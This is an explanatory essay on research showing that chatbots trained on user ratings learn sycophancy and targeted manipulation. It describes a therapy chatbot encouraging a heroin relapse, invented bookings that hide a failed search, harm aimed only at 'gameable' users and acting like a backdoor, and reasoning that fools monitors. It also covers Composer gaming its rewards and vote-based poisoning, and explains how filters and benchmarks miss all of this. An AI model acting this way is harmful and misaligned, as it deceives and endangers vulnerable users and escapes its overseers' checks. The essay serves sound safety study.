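Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers because the best-rated replies often directly contradicted the chatbot's safety training, and it could find them only by chance. Small differences may have added up. A safe chatbot asked about gambling will sometimes give a slightly softer warning than usual. If the softer warnings get better ratings, the next version gives them more often, and some of its replies are softer still.

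The paper by Williams and colleagues shows the rates of harmful behaviour before and after training only as bar charts, without printing the numbers. The conference version does give the average ratings for each setting.

| Setting | Rating before training | Rating after training | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.30 | 8.61 | Encouraging the harmful behaviour |
| Booking help | 2.91 | 8.28 | Concealing failed bookings |
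| Advice on actions | 8.35 | 9.50 | Leaving out the risks |
| Political questions | 6.76 | 9.62 | Endorsing the user's views, however extreme |

These ratings measure how much the simulated users liked the replies, not harm. To measure harm, the researchers mostly had GPT-4o-mini score the conversations. In the advice setting, they counted how often users went ahead with the risky action.

In therapy conversations, the trained chatbot began to encourage users' plans and stopped mentioning the consequences. It told a chef who had recovered from heroin addiction that taking the drug again before an important evening was a great idea. It also praised a pharmacist's plan to steal medication to pay for gambling, and helped with it.

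In the booking setting, the chatbot learned three ways around the error: inventing a successful booking, asking for more details as if nothing had happened, and raising doubts about whether the user should book at all, for example by bringing up the weather at the destination. Travellers will usually discover an invented booking when they arrive, but a user who has been talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking system had failed.

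In the advice setting, ratings rose by only 1.15 points, from an already high 8.35, but the chatbot greatly increased the proportion of users who took the harmful action. It did this partly by leaving out the action's drawbacks. When a transplant patient said that skipping a dose was tempting, the chatbot suggested that missing one would make little difference.

The chatbot was already sycophantic on political questions before training and became more so. When one user suggested that leaders sometimes need to use force, it agreed enthusiastically and praised Stalin.

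Some of these habits carried over to settings the chatbot had not been trained in. The version trained only on advice about actions consistently lied about bookings, where its average rating was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original model. The version trained on therapy talk scored 9.56 on political questions, almost as high as the version trained on those questions. But the version trained on bookings scored 3.87 in therapy talk, slightly lower than the original model. Training on one kind of flawed feedback can evidently teach a chatbot something broader about pleasing people, though it doesn't always.

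Harmful behaviour also increased significantly when the researchers repeated the experiments on the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2. They spent less effort tuning the training for Gemma-2, so they regard these results as a lower limit. The largest version has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model, so a moderate increase in size did not remove the problem.

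### Harming only the users who reward it

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to drink or steal, and many people would give a higher rating to a chatbot that told them a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into two groups. Gameable users give positive feedback to harmful replies, while the others do not. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the model playing a gameable user that the user wanted approval for overspending. For the other group, they told the model that the user wanted the chatbot to advise against it.

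Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote different character traits for the two groups in the chatbot's notes. The traits suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The notes did not state how a user would rate a reply, so the chatbot had to learn from the ratings which traits went with which preferences.

The researchers then varied the proportion of gameable users. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot behaved harmfully with them and appropriately with the others.

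For example, a chatbot trained on users of whom 2% were gameable responded differently to two nearly identical cases. In both, a restaurant owner called Mateo sent the same message asking for help controlling his anger after he had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. When the notes about him said he was receptive to feedback and willing to look for the causes of his anger, the chatbot praised him for recognizing the harm and suggested exploring those causes together. When the notes said he was easily influenced and thought the chatbot's advice was infallible, it blamed his staff and family and urged him to dominate them.

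In this example, the chatbot gives harmful encouragement to someone who has not asked for it. The notes alone change its reply. A company testing it with ordinary questions would probably get the appropriate reply, because such questions do not come with notes about a gullible user.

In computer security, a "backdoor" is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue appears. An attacker usually plants it, but here it arose unintentionally from ordinary ratings. Williams and colleagues point out that users could also create a backdoor, deliberately or by accident, if their feedback taught a chatbot to behave harmfully only with people who share their profile.

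The chatbot learned that people described as gullible tended to reward encouragement. Williams and colleagues note that the gameable users in therapy talk are not gullible in how they rate. They know what they want to hear and consistently give high ratings only to replies that provide it. The chatbot did not need to persuade them of anything to get a good rating, so it would be misleading to say that it had found the users who were easiest to fool.

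### Why targeting pays

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and harmful advice raises their ratings by 3 points but lowers everyone else's by 6. If the chatbot gives harmful advice to everyone, the average rating changes by

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 6 = 0.06 − 5.88 = −5.82

If it gives harmful advice only to gameable users, the average changes by

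0.02 × 3 = +0.06

Training on ratings would quickly steer a chatbot away from harming all users. But a chatbot that harmed only the gameable 2% would still score slightly higher than one that treated everyone well. Williams and colleagues likewise write that a model can maximize the reward only by treating gameable users differently from everyone else.

In the idealized formula described earlier, the effect of training on a response depends on the rewards for responses to the same prompt, which includes the notes about the user, and not on the overall average. If harmful advice gains 3 points with a certain kind of user, the effect under this formula is equally strong whether those users make up 50% of the population or only 2%, where the average gain is just 0.06 points.

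In practice, the model also needs enough examples to learn from. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' summary of the study, argues that the absolute number of gameable examples may matter more than their share. A model can learn to talk about Paris even though far less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. Meta's heart predictor learned from a million examples, 2% of which is 20,000. On a product with 500 million weekly users, 2% is 10 million people.

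The ranking in the training loop could also magnify a small group's influence. Only the top sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25%, became thumbs-up examples. If the 2% of conversations that involved gameable users all ranked that high, they would make up 32% of those examples. This is the maximum, and it assumes that the researchers ranked all the conversations together, as their published algorithm does.

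We can check the argument using the study's ratings. The first two columns of this table give the average ratings that Williams and colleagues report for therapy talk, and the last combines them for a population in which 2% of users are gameable.

| Version of the chatbot | Gameable users | Other users | Average with 2% gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained on gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
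| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

The chatbot trained only on gameable users was very unpopular with everyone else. Releasing it to the mixed population would have lowered the average rating by more than five points, much as in the invented example. The chatbot trained on the mixed population became more popular with both groups.

The chatbot's average rating rose by 0.39 points, of which only about 0.04 came from gameable users. The other 0.35 or so came from users it was treating appropriately, who liked its replies a little better than before. A company running an A/B test would see a modest improvement in this average, and most of it would be genuine. If the company asked a random sample of users, about 98 in 100 would have no harmful reply to report.

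Gameable users also rated the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users lower than the one trained only on them (6.50 versus 8.61). The researchers report in their summary that the proportion of gameable users made almost no difference to how much harmful behaviour those users received. Both findings could be true, because harm was measured as the share of replies above a certain threshold. A reply just over the threshold counts the same as an extreme one, but a gameable user may prefer the extreme one. Measured by ratings alone, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users made about half the possible gain with that group.

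### Favourite colours and identical openings

The word "gullible" in the notes might have made it too easy for the model to tell which users would reward harmful advice. After reviewers raised this, the researchers ran four more versions of therapy talk in which half the users were gameable, with no mention of gullibility in the notes.

In one version, the gameable users differed from the others only in their favourite colour. A gameable user might wear a lucky red armband, and another user might keep a blue stress ball at work. The chatbot learned to harm the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when it was given notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may at first make a safety-trained model more careful, so that it takes longer to find the harmful replies that get high ratings.

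The colour result shows that the chatbot can single out vulnerable users without recognizing that they are vulnerable. It can use any characteristic that correlates with users rewarding harmful advice, even one that would mean nothing to a person checking the notes. A company could delete every mention of loneliness or dependence from its memory feature and still leave information that the chatbot could use this way.

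The other three versions had no notes at all:

- **Clear differences in wording.** Gameable users' first messages leaned towards the harmful action, while the others' were more likely to express shame or a wish to stop. The chatbot learned to target gameable users faster than it had with notes.
- **Subtle differences in wording.** The two groups' first messages were hard to tell apart. The chatbot struggled to distinguish them after one message but did better after two.
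- **Identical openings.** Both groups began with the same messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they responded to its first reply. By the end of training, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with the others.

The conference version of the paper gives the 75% and 20% figures for both the subtle differences and the identical openings. The figure for gameable users may be a little low, because GPT-4o-mini classified encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only when it detected that the user was gullible. The researchers estimate that this capped the score at about 85% or 90%, though the rate still reached 100% on the most harmful topics.

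In the version with identical openings, a fifth of the conversations with users who did not want harmful advice were harmful anyway. Whether training tolerates such mistakes depends on how common gameable users are. With the invented gains and losses from before, and half the users gameable, this behaviour still raises the average rating:

0.5 × 0.75 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.20 × 6 = +0.53

If only 2% are gameable, the same behaviour lowers it:

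0.02 × 0.75 × 3 − 0.98 × 0.20 × 6 = −1.13

The chatbot would then need much better evidence before harmful advice was worth the risk. With these numbers, giving it is worthwhile only when the chance that the user is gameable exceeds two-thirds. If half of all users are gameable, a cue that is more than twice as common among them as among the rest is enough. If only 2% are gameable, the cue must be more than 98 times as common among them.

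The study is strong evidence that a chatbot can target a group of just 2% of users when its notes clearly distinguish them, and that it can detect faint signals when gameable users are common. It did not test faint signals with a small group. Williams and colleagues expect the rates of 75% and 20% to change with the proportion of gameable users. A real chatbot might have only faint signals about a small group, but it could also have months of conversations to learn from instead of a few lines of notes.

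## Do safety training, filtering and standard tests catch the behaviour?

Williams and colleagues tried three safeguards against feedback gaming on their Llama chatbot: adding safety training, removing harmful conversations from the training data, and running standard tests. Safety training barely helped, filtering helped in some settings, and the tests mostly showed nothing wrong. Later work suggests that better filters and more realistic tests would catch more of the behaviour, but little of that work involves models trained on users' ratings.

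### Adding safety data

In each round of training, the researchers mixed in examples from HH-RLHF or from PKU SafeRLHF, another public dataset of paired responses. They labelled the preferred response in each pair good and the other bad so KTO could use both. They hoped this would keep the chatbot from ever trying the most harmful replies. But even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, harm in therapy conversations fell only a little, and neither dataset worked much better than the other.

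A likely reason is that the safety examples and the ratings applied to different prompts. A chatbot can learn to refuse a stranger's request for help with a crime and also learn to encourage a dependent user who wants to gamble. The safety data did not directly penalize that encouragement. The researchers could have tested this explanation by adding safety examples written as therapy conversations with notes about the user, but they did not.

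Meta's training on hearts had a similar gap. Han and colleagues used their safety reward on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers and their heart reward on prompts from ordinary users, because they found it important to use each reward model on the kind of prompt it was trained for. As a result, the safety reward did not score the replies that were scored for hearts.

### Filtering the conversations

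An outsider can usually see that a chatbot should not praise a relapse, even if the user gave it a thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues therefore had a veto model, GPT-4o-mini, check the conversations before the chatbot learned from them. They tried four versions:

- The veto model answered a short question about whether the chatbot's responses were harmful, and the researchers discarded the conversations it flagged.
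- The veto model applied a long list of principles covering honesty, privacy, discrimination, medical advice and much else.
- The veto model rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything above 2.
- The veto model answered the short question again, but the researchers used the flagged replies as examples of what not to do.

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. The advantages of the five-point scale and the negative examples did not add up when the two were used together.

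In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a flight from San Francisco to Bali and mentioned being nervous about the monkeys at the temples. When the flight search failed, the chatbot trained with the filter planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, and its plan left out the failed search.

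The researchers had expected the filter to fail on bookings only if it could not see the failed search, but they had shown it the error and told it that hiding errors from the user was an example of deception.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers examined the conversations that had passed the filter. In the booking and advice settings, many of these were still harmful because the veto model had missed subtler kinds of steering. In the therapy and political settings, the remaining conversations were much less harmful than the chatbot's usual output, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the veto model had classified as harmless.

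As an invented example, suppose the filter removes replies that score above 2 for harm, and users' favourites among the rest score about 1.9. Training moves the chatbot's average score towards 1.9. If the average reaches 1.9 and scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 42% of replies will score above 2. The filter will keep those replies out of the next round of training, but users will already have received them.

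A company could also run the filter on replies before users see them. That might have worked in therapy talk, where GPT-4o-mini detected the harm, but Williams and colleagues tested filters only on training data.

The question may have contributed as much as the veto model to the failure in the booking setting. When asked about harm in general, GPT-4o-mini let through many conversations in which the chatbot had nudged the user not to book. It detected this behaviour when the researchers asked about it specifically while measuring their results. Specific questions seem to work better, but developers can ask them only about tricks they already know.

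*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) offers a partial way around this: a language model predicts what bad behaviour a set of training data would teach, and a filter uses those predictions. The researchers tested the method on four models, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B, using ordinary chat data. When they made 10% of the data sycophantic, the filter with predictions left the models with the least misalignment on a multiple-choice test, while discarding half the data at random did not help. However, the chat data was fixed, whereas the chatbot in the simulations kept producing new replies, and those the filter missed kept getting higher ratings.

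*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) provides more evidence that harmless-looking data can teach bad habits. It describes models trained on records of tasks carried out by another model with an adversarial disposition. Removing that model's visibly harmful actions did not make the records safe to train on. The cause was different from GPT-4o's, since no user ratings were involved, but checking only for visible harm would have been the same mistake in both cases.

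### Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity

Williams and colleagues tested their trained chatbots on three public benchmarks. The first two come from the 2023 study of sycophancy by Sharma, Tong and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 1,070 quiz questions in 4 versions | Whether accuracy changes when the user suggests or rejects an answer |
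| Sycophantic feedback | 210 prompts in 5 versions | Whether feedback on a poem, argument or solution depends on the user's attitude to it |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 400 unfinished sentences, 25 completions each | How often at least one completion is toxic |

Training often made no difference to benchmark scores, even when every simulated user was gameable. When only 2% of users in therapy conversations were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores were indistinguishable from the original's. Chatbots trained with added safety data scored better but were still harmful in therapy conversations. A company relying on these scores would have concluded that its safety training had worked.

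Standard tests can miss the behaviour partly because they measure other things. A chatbot can answer quiz questions accurately and still encourage someone to gamble. A test for toxic language will miss harmful advice that is warm and polite.

The other reason is that the behaviour depended on cues missing from the benchmarks. The researchers asked a chatbot trained on users, 10% of whom were gameable, whether someone who had never tried methamphetamine should take it. The chatbot advised strongly against it. When they added two lines of notes describing the user as overly dependent on the chatbot and inclined to treat its words as absolute truth, it recommended the drug. Asking the chatbot about its principles would not have exposed this, since it said that recommending drugs was never excusable.

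The harmful behaviour carried over easily to kinds of problem that the researchers had left out of training, so the benchmarks were missing something fairly general. This counted against an explanation the researchers had considered for the unchanged scores, that the chatbots had learned something too narrow to appear elsewhere.

Newer tests come closer to the situations that matter. The ELEPHANT test, which Yang and colleagues used on open models, consists of requests for personal advice, though without notes describing a gullible user. *TherapyProbe* (2026) tests mental-health chatbots over several turns, using simulated patients with 12 personas. It found that chatbots that pass single-turn safety tests can still do harm in longer conversations, as supportive replies add up to a bad outcome. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) focuses on measuring and detecting manipulation aimed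 at vulnerable users.

Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting a model's replies to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, because those conversations contain the cues it may have learned. Only the developer can do this, since outsiders do not have the training conversations.

### What the chatbot wrote about its reasons

The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning in a "scratchpad" that the user would not see before it replied. It had not done this during training. They hoped to learn whether reasoning would lead it to reconsider harmful advice and, if not, how it would justify the advice.

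The chatbot almost never reconsidered. In the most extreme case, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. One of 20 replies advised against the drug, the only time the researchers saw reasoning lead the chatbot to reconsider. In another reply, the chatbot misread the notes as saying that the user would die without the drug.

The chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", psychologists' term for constructing arguments for a conclusion one already favours. Occasionally it stated a sinister motive, such as keeping control over the user's life.

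Such statements are weak evidence of what the chatbot intended. Earlier studies had shown that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to keep asking why it wanted each goal, because its explanations were otherwise vague. This may have led it to write more elaborate motives than it would have unprompted. The researchers read examples of the reasoning but did not measure how common each kind was.

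The reasoning can still expose a problem. In the Bali conversation, the chatbot trained without a filter wrote that "Mentioning the error is not helpful", which would have alerted anyone reading it. The chatbot trained with a filter wrote only about monkeys and alternative plans, so its reasoning looked harmless unless the reader knew that the search had failed. This is a single pair of examples, but it shows why a company can't treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof that nothing is wrong.

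Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied this problem more systematically in the same Llama model. They had the model write out its reasoning and used reinforcement learning to teach it a preference, such as choosing a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Then they gave it principles that required the opposite. The more training it had, the less it followed the principles and the more its reasoning twisted them to fit what it had been trained to do.

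Howe and Carroll then tested whether a monitor, a second model that checks the first, would notice. The original Llama model, used as the monitor, caught some violations when it read only the final answer but missed them when it also read the reasoning. This happened more often as training went on. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was fooled by at most two of about 60 answers. That is encouraging, but companies often use small monitors because large ones are slow and expensive.

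Howe and Carroll point out that this would be a problem even if written reasoning were perfectly faithful, because a model might accurately record an argument that was biased from the start. They ran each experiment only once, and every training example rewarded the unwanted behaviour. They leave open whether a model would reason this way only with users who reward it.

### Replaying real conversations

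Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the 2024 study, have since worked at OpenAI on a more realistic kind of test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Other models then grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are a forecast of how often the model will misbehave in use, which OpenAI can check after release.

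Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed conversations to avoid three weaknesses of conventional tests, which can cover too few situations, use unrepresentative prompts and be easy for a model to recognize as tests. They compared this method with a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly. According to OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the company introduced those prompts because its earlier tests had become too easy, but error rates on the difficult prompts do not represent average use. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, replaying conversations had correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

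The table shows forecasts for three behaviours that resemble those in the simulations, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The test predicted the large rise in lying about tools, the closest match to the invented bookings. It missed a rise in emotional reliance, which is closer to what happened in therapy talk. The test covered 20 categories, none of which was sycophancy. On average, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change, although they were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed most.

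Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as a test. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of samples in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real or replayed conversations. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test is therefore less likely to change its behaviour in a replayed conversation.

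This method could catch targeting only if harmful replies were frequent enough and the graders recognized them as harmful. For GPT-5.4, the team designed its audit to find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies. If 2% of users received harmful replies to everything they wrote, the rate would be around 2,000 per 100,000, and the audit should find it easily. If those users received a harmful reply to only one message in a thousand, the rate would be around 2 per 100,000, below the threshold.

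OpenAI has continued to report this kind of test. The commentary *GPT-5.5 The System Card* describes mixed results for GPT-5.5, with more overconfident answers but fewer made-up tool results. These studies test ways of detecting misbehaviour in current models but do not show whether users' ratings caused it.

### From an 8-billion-parameter model to current systems

Williams and colleagues found that larger models also learned harmful behaviour, but their published tests of safeguards all used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and a current model would probably be better at noticing a chatbot steering users away from a booking. Howe and Carroll's results with a stronger monitor support this. But today's chatbots are also more capable, and may find subtler ways to please users than the Llama model did.

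In therapy talk, GPT-4o-mini removed the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones, so a better filter would not necessarily have helped. A stricter threshold might help, but it would also discard more good conversations. It is unclear whether a larger model would generalize from borderline examples in the same way.

The simulated users may have made the safeguards look worse than they are. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that learned to exploit the predictable phrasing of a language model playing the user, which raised their training scores without a matching improvement at the task. Varying the simulated user's replies reduced the problem. In the 2024 study, most of the ratings came from copies of one model with fixed instructions, which may have made them unusually consistent. Real users are less consistent, so a filter might work better against behaviour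 learned from them.

The finding about benchmarks should carry over best, because it does not depend on the size of the model. No test can reveal behaviour that depends on a cue unless the test includes that cue. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend safeguards specific to memory and personalization. A developer could start by asking the same question with different users' notes attached and comparing the answers. Choosing which notes to vary is hard, since the cue in one of the simulations was a user's favourite colour.

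## Does training on approval do the same with real people?

In experiments with real people, models trained on approval became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, and a live chatbot trained on clicks became more cheerful and less helpful. No published experiment appears to show a model learning from real users' ratings to give harmful advice only to the people who would reward it. The evidence for that still comes from simulations by Williams and colleagues.

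### Objections to the simulated users

One objection to the simulations is that language models, not real people, played the users. The models followed instructions about what to like, so the chatbot learned to please characters that the researchers had written. Some settings were also contrived. The booking system failed every time, whereas a real one usually works.

Williams and colleagues reply that the feedback in their study needs to be realistic only for a small minority of users, because the chatbot still learned to target gameable users when they made up 2% of all users. They expect some real people to give such feedback because people like validation, rate advice before they see its consequences, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may also want to make it misbehave. The researchers present their results as a case study of what can go wrong and do not estimate how often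 it happens.

This is a good answer to the complaint that most people are unlike the simulated users, but it is less convincing about how consistently the minority would rate. The simulated users always applied the same standard, whereas real people rate occasionally and for many reasons. A thumbs-down for a slow reply, for example, doesn't show whether the user wanted encouragement to gamble. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which includes a survey of ChatGPT users, found that their feedback was mostly about technical faults, wrong information, speed and quality, and less often about harmful or biased responses.

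A large product could partly make up for this by collecting many ratings. Suppose 10 million gameable users send ten messages a week each and rate one message in a thousand. That gives 100,000 ratings a week, and if 1% concern some temptation, 1,000 are relevant. Nobody knows whether 1,000 inconsistent ratings would be enough.

The broken booking system matters less, because the chatbot could learn the same habit from any failure that users can't see. In *RLHS* (2025), training a model on immediate ratings in a marketplace setting steadily raised user satisfaction while the real benefit to users fell below zero. The model also learned to make false claims about products, for example that one had 8K resolution.

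Williams and colleagues did not repeat their experiments with people because it would have been very costly and perhaps unethical. Instead, they point to a study with human evaluators that appeared at about the same time.

### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark.

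The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters using three rewards. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this substitute after a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

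People then judged answers from the models before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had written each answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
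|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training, but people approved of them more often. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. In the first row, people's judgments after training were less accurate than chance. The reward in that row came from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, so more careful raters did not prevent the problem.

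The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was hard to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find.

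Careless judging does not explain the results, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors when judging the trained model's output. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed rewards, not from reinforcement learning in general.

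These evaluators were paid to check answers to someone else's questions. They had little time, no personal stake in the topic, and no chance to see how the advice turned out. The models had no information about the evaluators, so the study shows that training can produce answers that mislead people in general, but it can't show whether models learn to target particular people. The Chatbot Arena result is closest to product feedback because those voters rate answers to their own questions, as users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down.

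Williams and colleagues call the study a conservative estimate of what would happen with users, since a model that has information about its rater has more to exploit. That is reasonable for personal advice. But Wen and colleagues chose tasks that are hard to check in a few minutes, and many everyday requests are easier to check, such as a recipe that the user can cook the same day.

### Training on hearts in a live chatbot

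Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions and tested it on the public. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction, though they admit that choosing one often begins with "vibes". They found that messages that had received hearts tended to be encouraging, so the finished chatbot was cheerful partly because they had chosen hearts as the signal.

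They also tested whether a reward model can learn to compare answers from clicks that each rate a single response. They took a public dataset of paired responses, kept one response at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. This suggests that the format of click data is not a serious problem, but the labels came from annotators, so the experiment did not test users' reasons for clicking.

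The finished heart predictor scored a response with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta saw in A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the predictor to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, would probably have passed a check based on the predictor alone, because users liked it.

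The table compares the three versions that Meta tested on users. The predicted scores, helpfulness and safety figures come from offline tests.

| Weight on hearts | Predicted heart score | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +18% | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +33% | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

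Users gave more hearts as the predicted score rose, so the chatbot had learned to please people rather than merely exploit a flaw in the predictor. But the reward model trained on annotators' judgments rated the more popular versions as less helpful.

The smaller gain in hearts is much less certain than the 28% gain. Its reported 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, and a correct interval would probably be wider. The researchers assigned users to versions at random but calculated the interval as if every prompt were independent, although one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

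Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their responses with about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says the day is going badly. The original chatbot ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the response with the higher heart score ends with encouragement and a list of resources. Han and colleagues explain that a response without a follow-up question is more likely to get a heart. HH had the opposite fault of trying too hard to keep people talking. What a chatbot learns from approval seems to depend on when people click as well as what they like.

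The researchers did not test for deception. They also did not break down the results by type of user, only by type of conversation, so they could have missed any targeting.

### Newer products that learn from their users

Meta also runs a service where people chat with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind it. They trained predictors for several kinds of user feedback, including thumbs-ups, hearts and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. After a small study, they concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

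Some of their reasons match what happened with hearts. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often rewarded the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when people were saying thanks and good night. The share of positive ratings varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could score the activity instead of the response. The predictors also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

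Nie and colleagues write that the clicks at the end of conversations reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. This overstates the similarity, because wishing someone good night is ordinary politeness that doesn't endorse a false belief or a bad plan, and they report no measurement of sycophancy.

Their twelfth version failed in a different way. The main reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored its responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, well above the usual 50–65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. When the company tested this version on the public, use per active user fell by 2.9%, and the model used many more emojis. It had learned to exploit the reward model without pleasing people, whereas the chatbot trained on hearts did please them. A company can detect the first kind of failure by watching how users react,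 but the second kind makes those reactions look better.

After this, the team aimed to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. They still used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but only to help select example responses for the model to imitate. They also kept optimizing for engagement, which rose in seven of the eight versions they released publicly.

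Another experiment by Nie and colleagues shows why it is hard to trace a habit to the reward. They removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Some of the cheerfulness of a chatbot trained on clicks could come from similar copying.

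Composer, a coding assistant, learns from its users much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that its maker, Cursor, can release a retrained version as often as every five hours, using rewards based on how users respond to its work. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

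Composer also learned to game its rewards. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking too many clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta's chatbots learned to ask too few questions, but both problems came from how the companies collected and scored feedback.

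Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to get work done will notice. This is plausible for code, since users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit and can see whether it works. But the students in the 2024 study ran their own tests and still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs. The argument is weaker for personal advice, where a user may be pleased with a reply that does harm later. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it also depends on the reward capturing what users want. Gameable users, however, may want the harmful reply.

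### Steering a model on purpose

People could also use their ratings to change a model for everyone else. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this in the laboratory in *LLM Hypnosis*, acting as a malicious user who could only write prompts and vote on the responses. They mixed these votes with ordinary feedback and trained small open models on both.

In one test, the researchers tried to make a model treat an invented animal as real. The model went from choosing the false claim on 5% of multiple-choice questions to choosing it on 65%. The attack also worked with false financial news. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the tampering. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes and much less on their share of the data. Williams and colleagues had suggested the same about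 gameable users.

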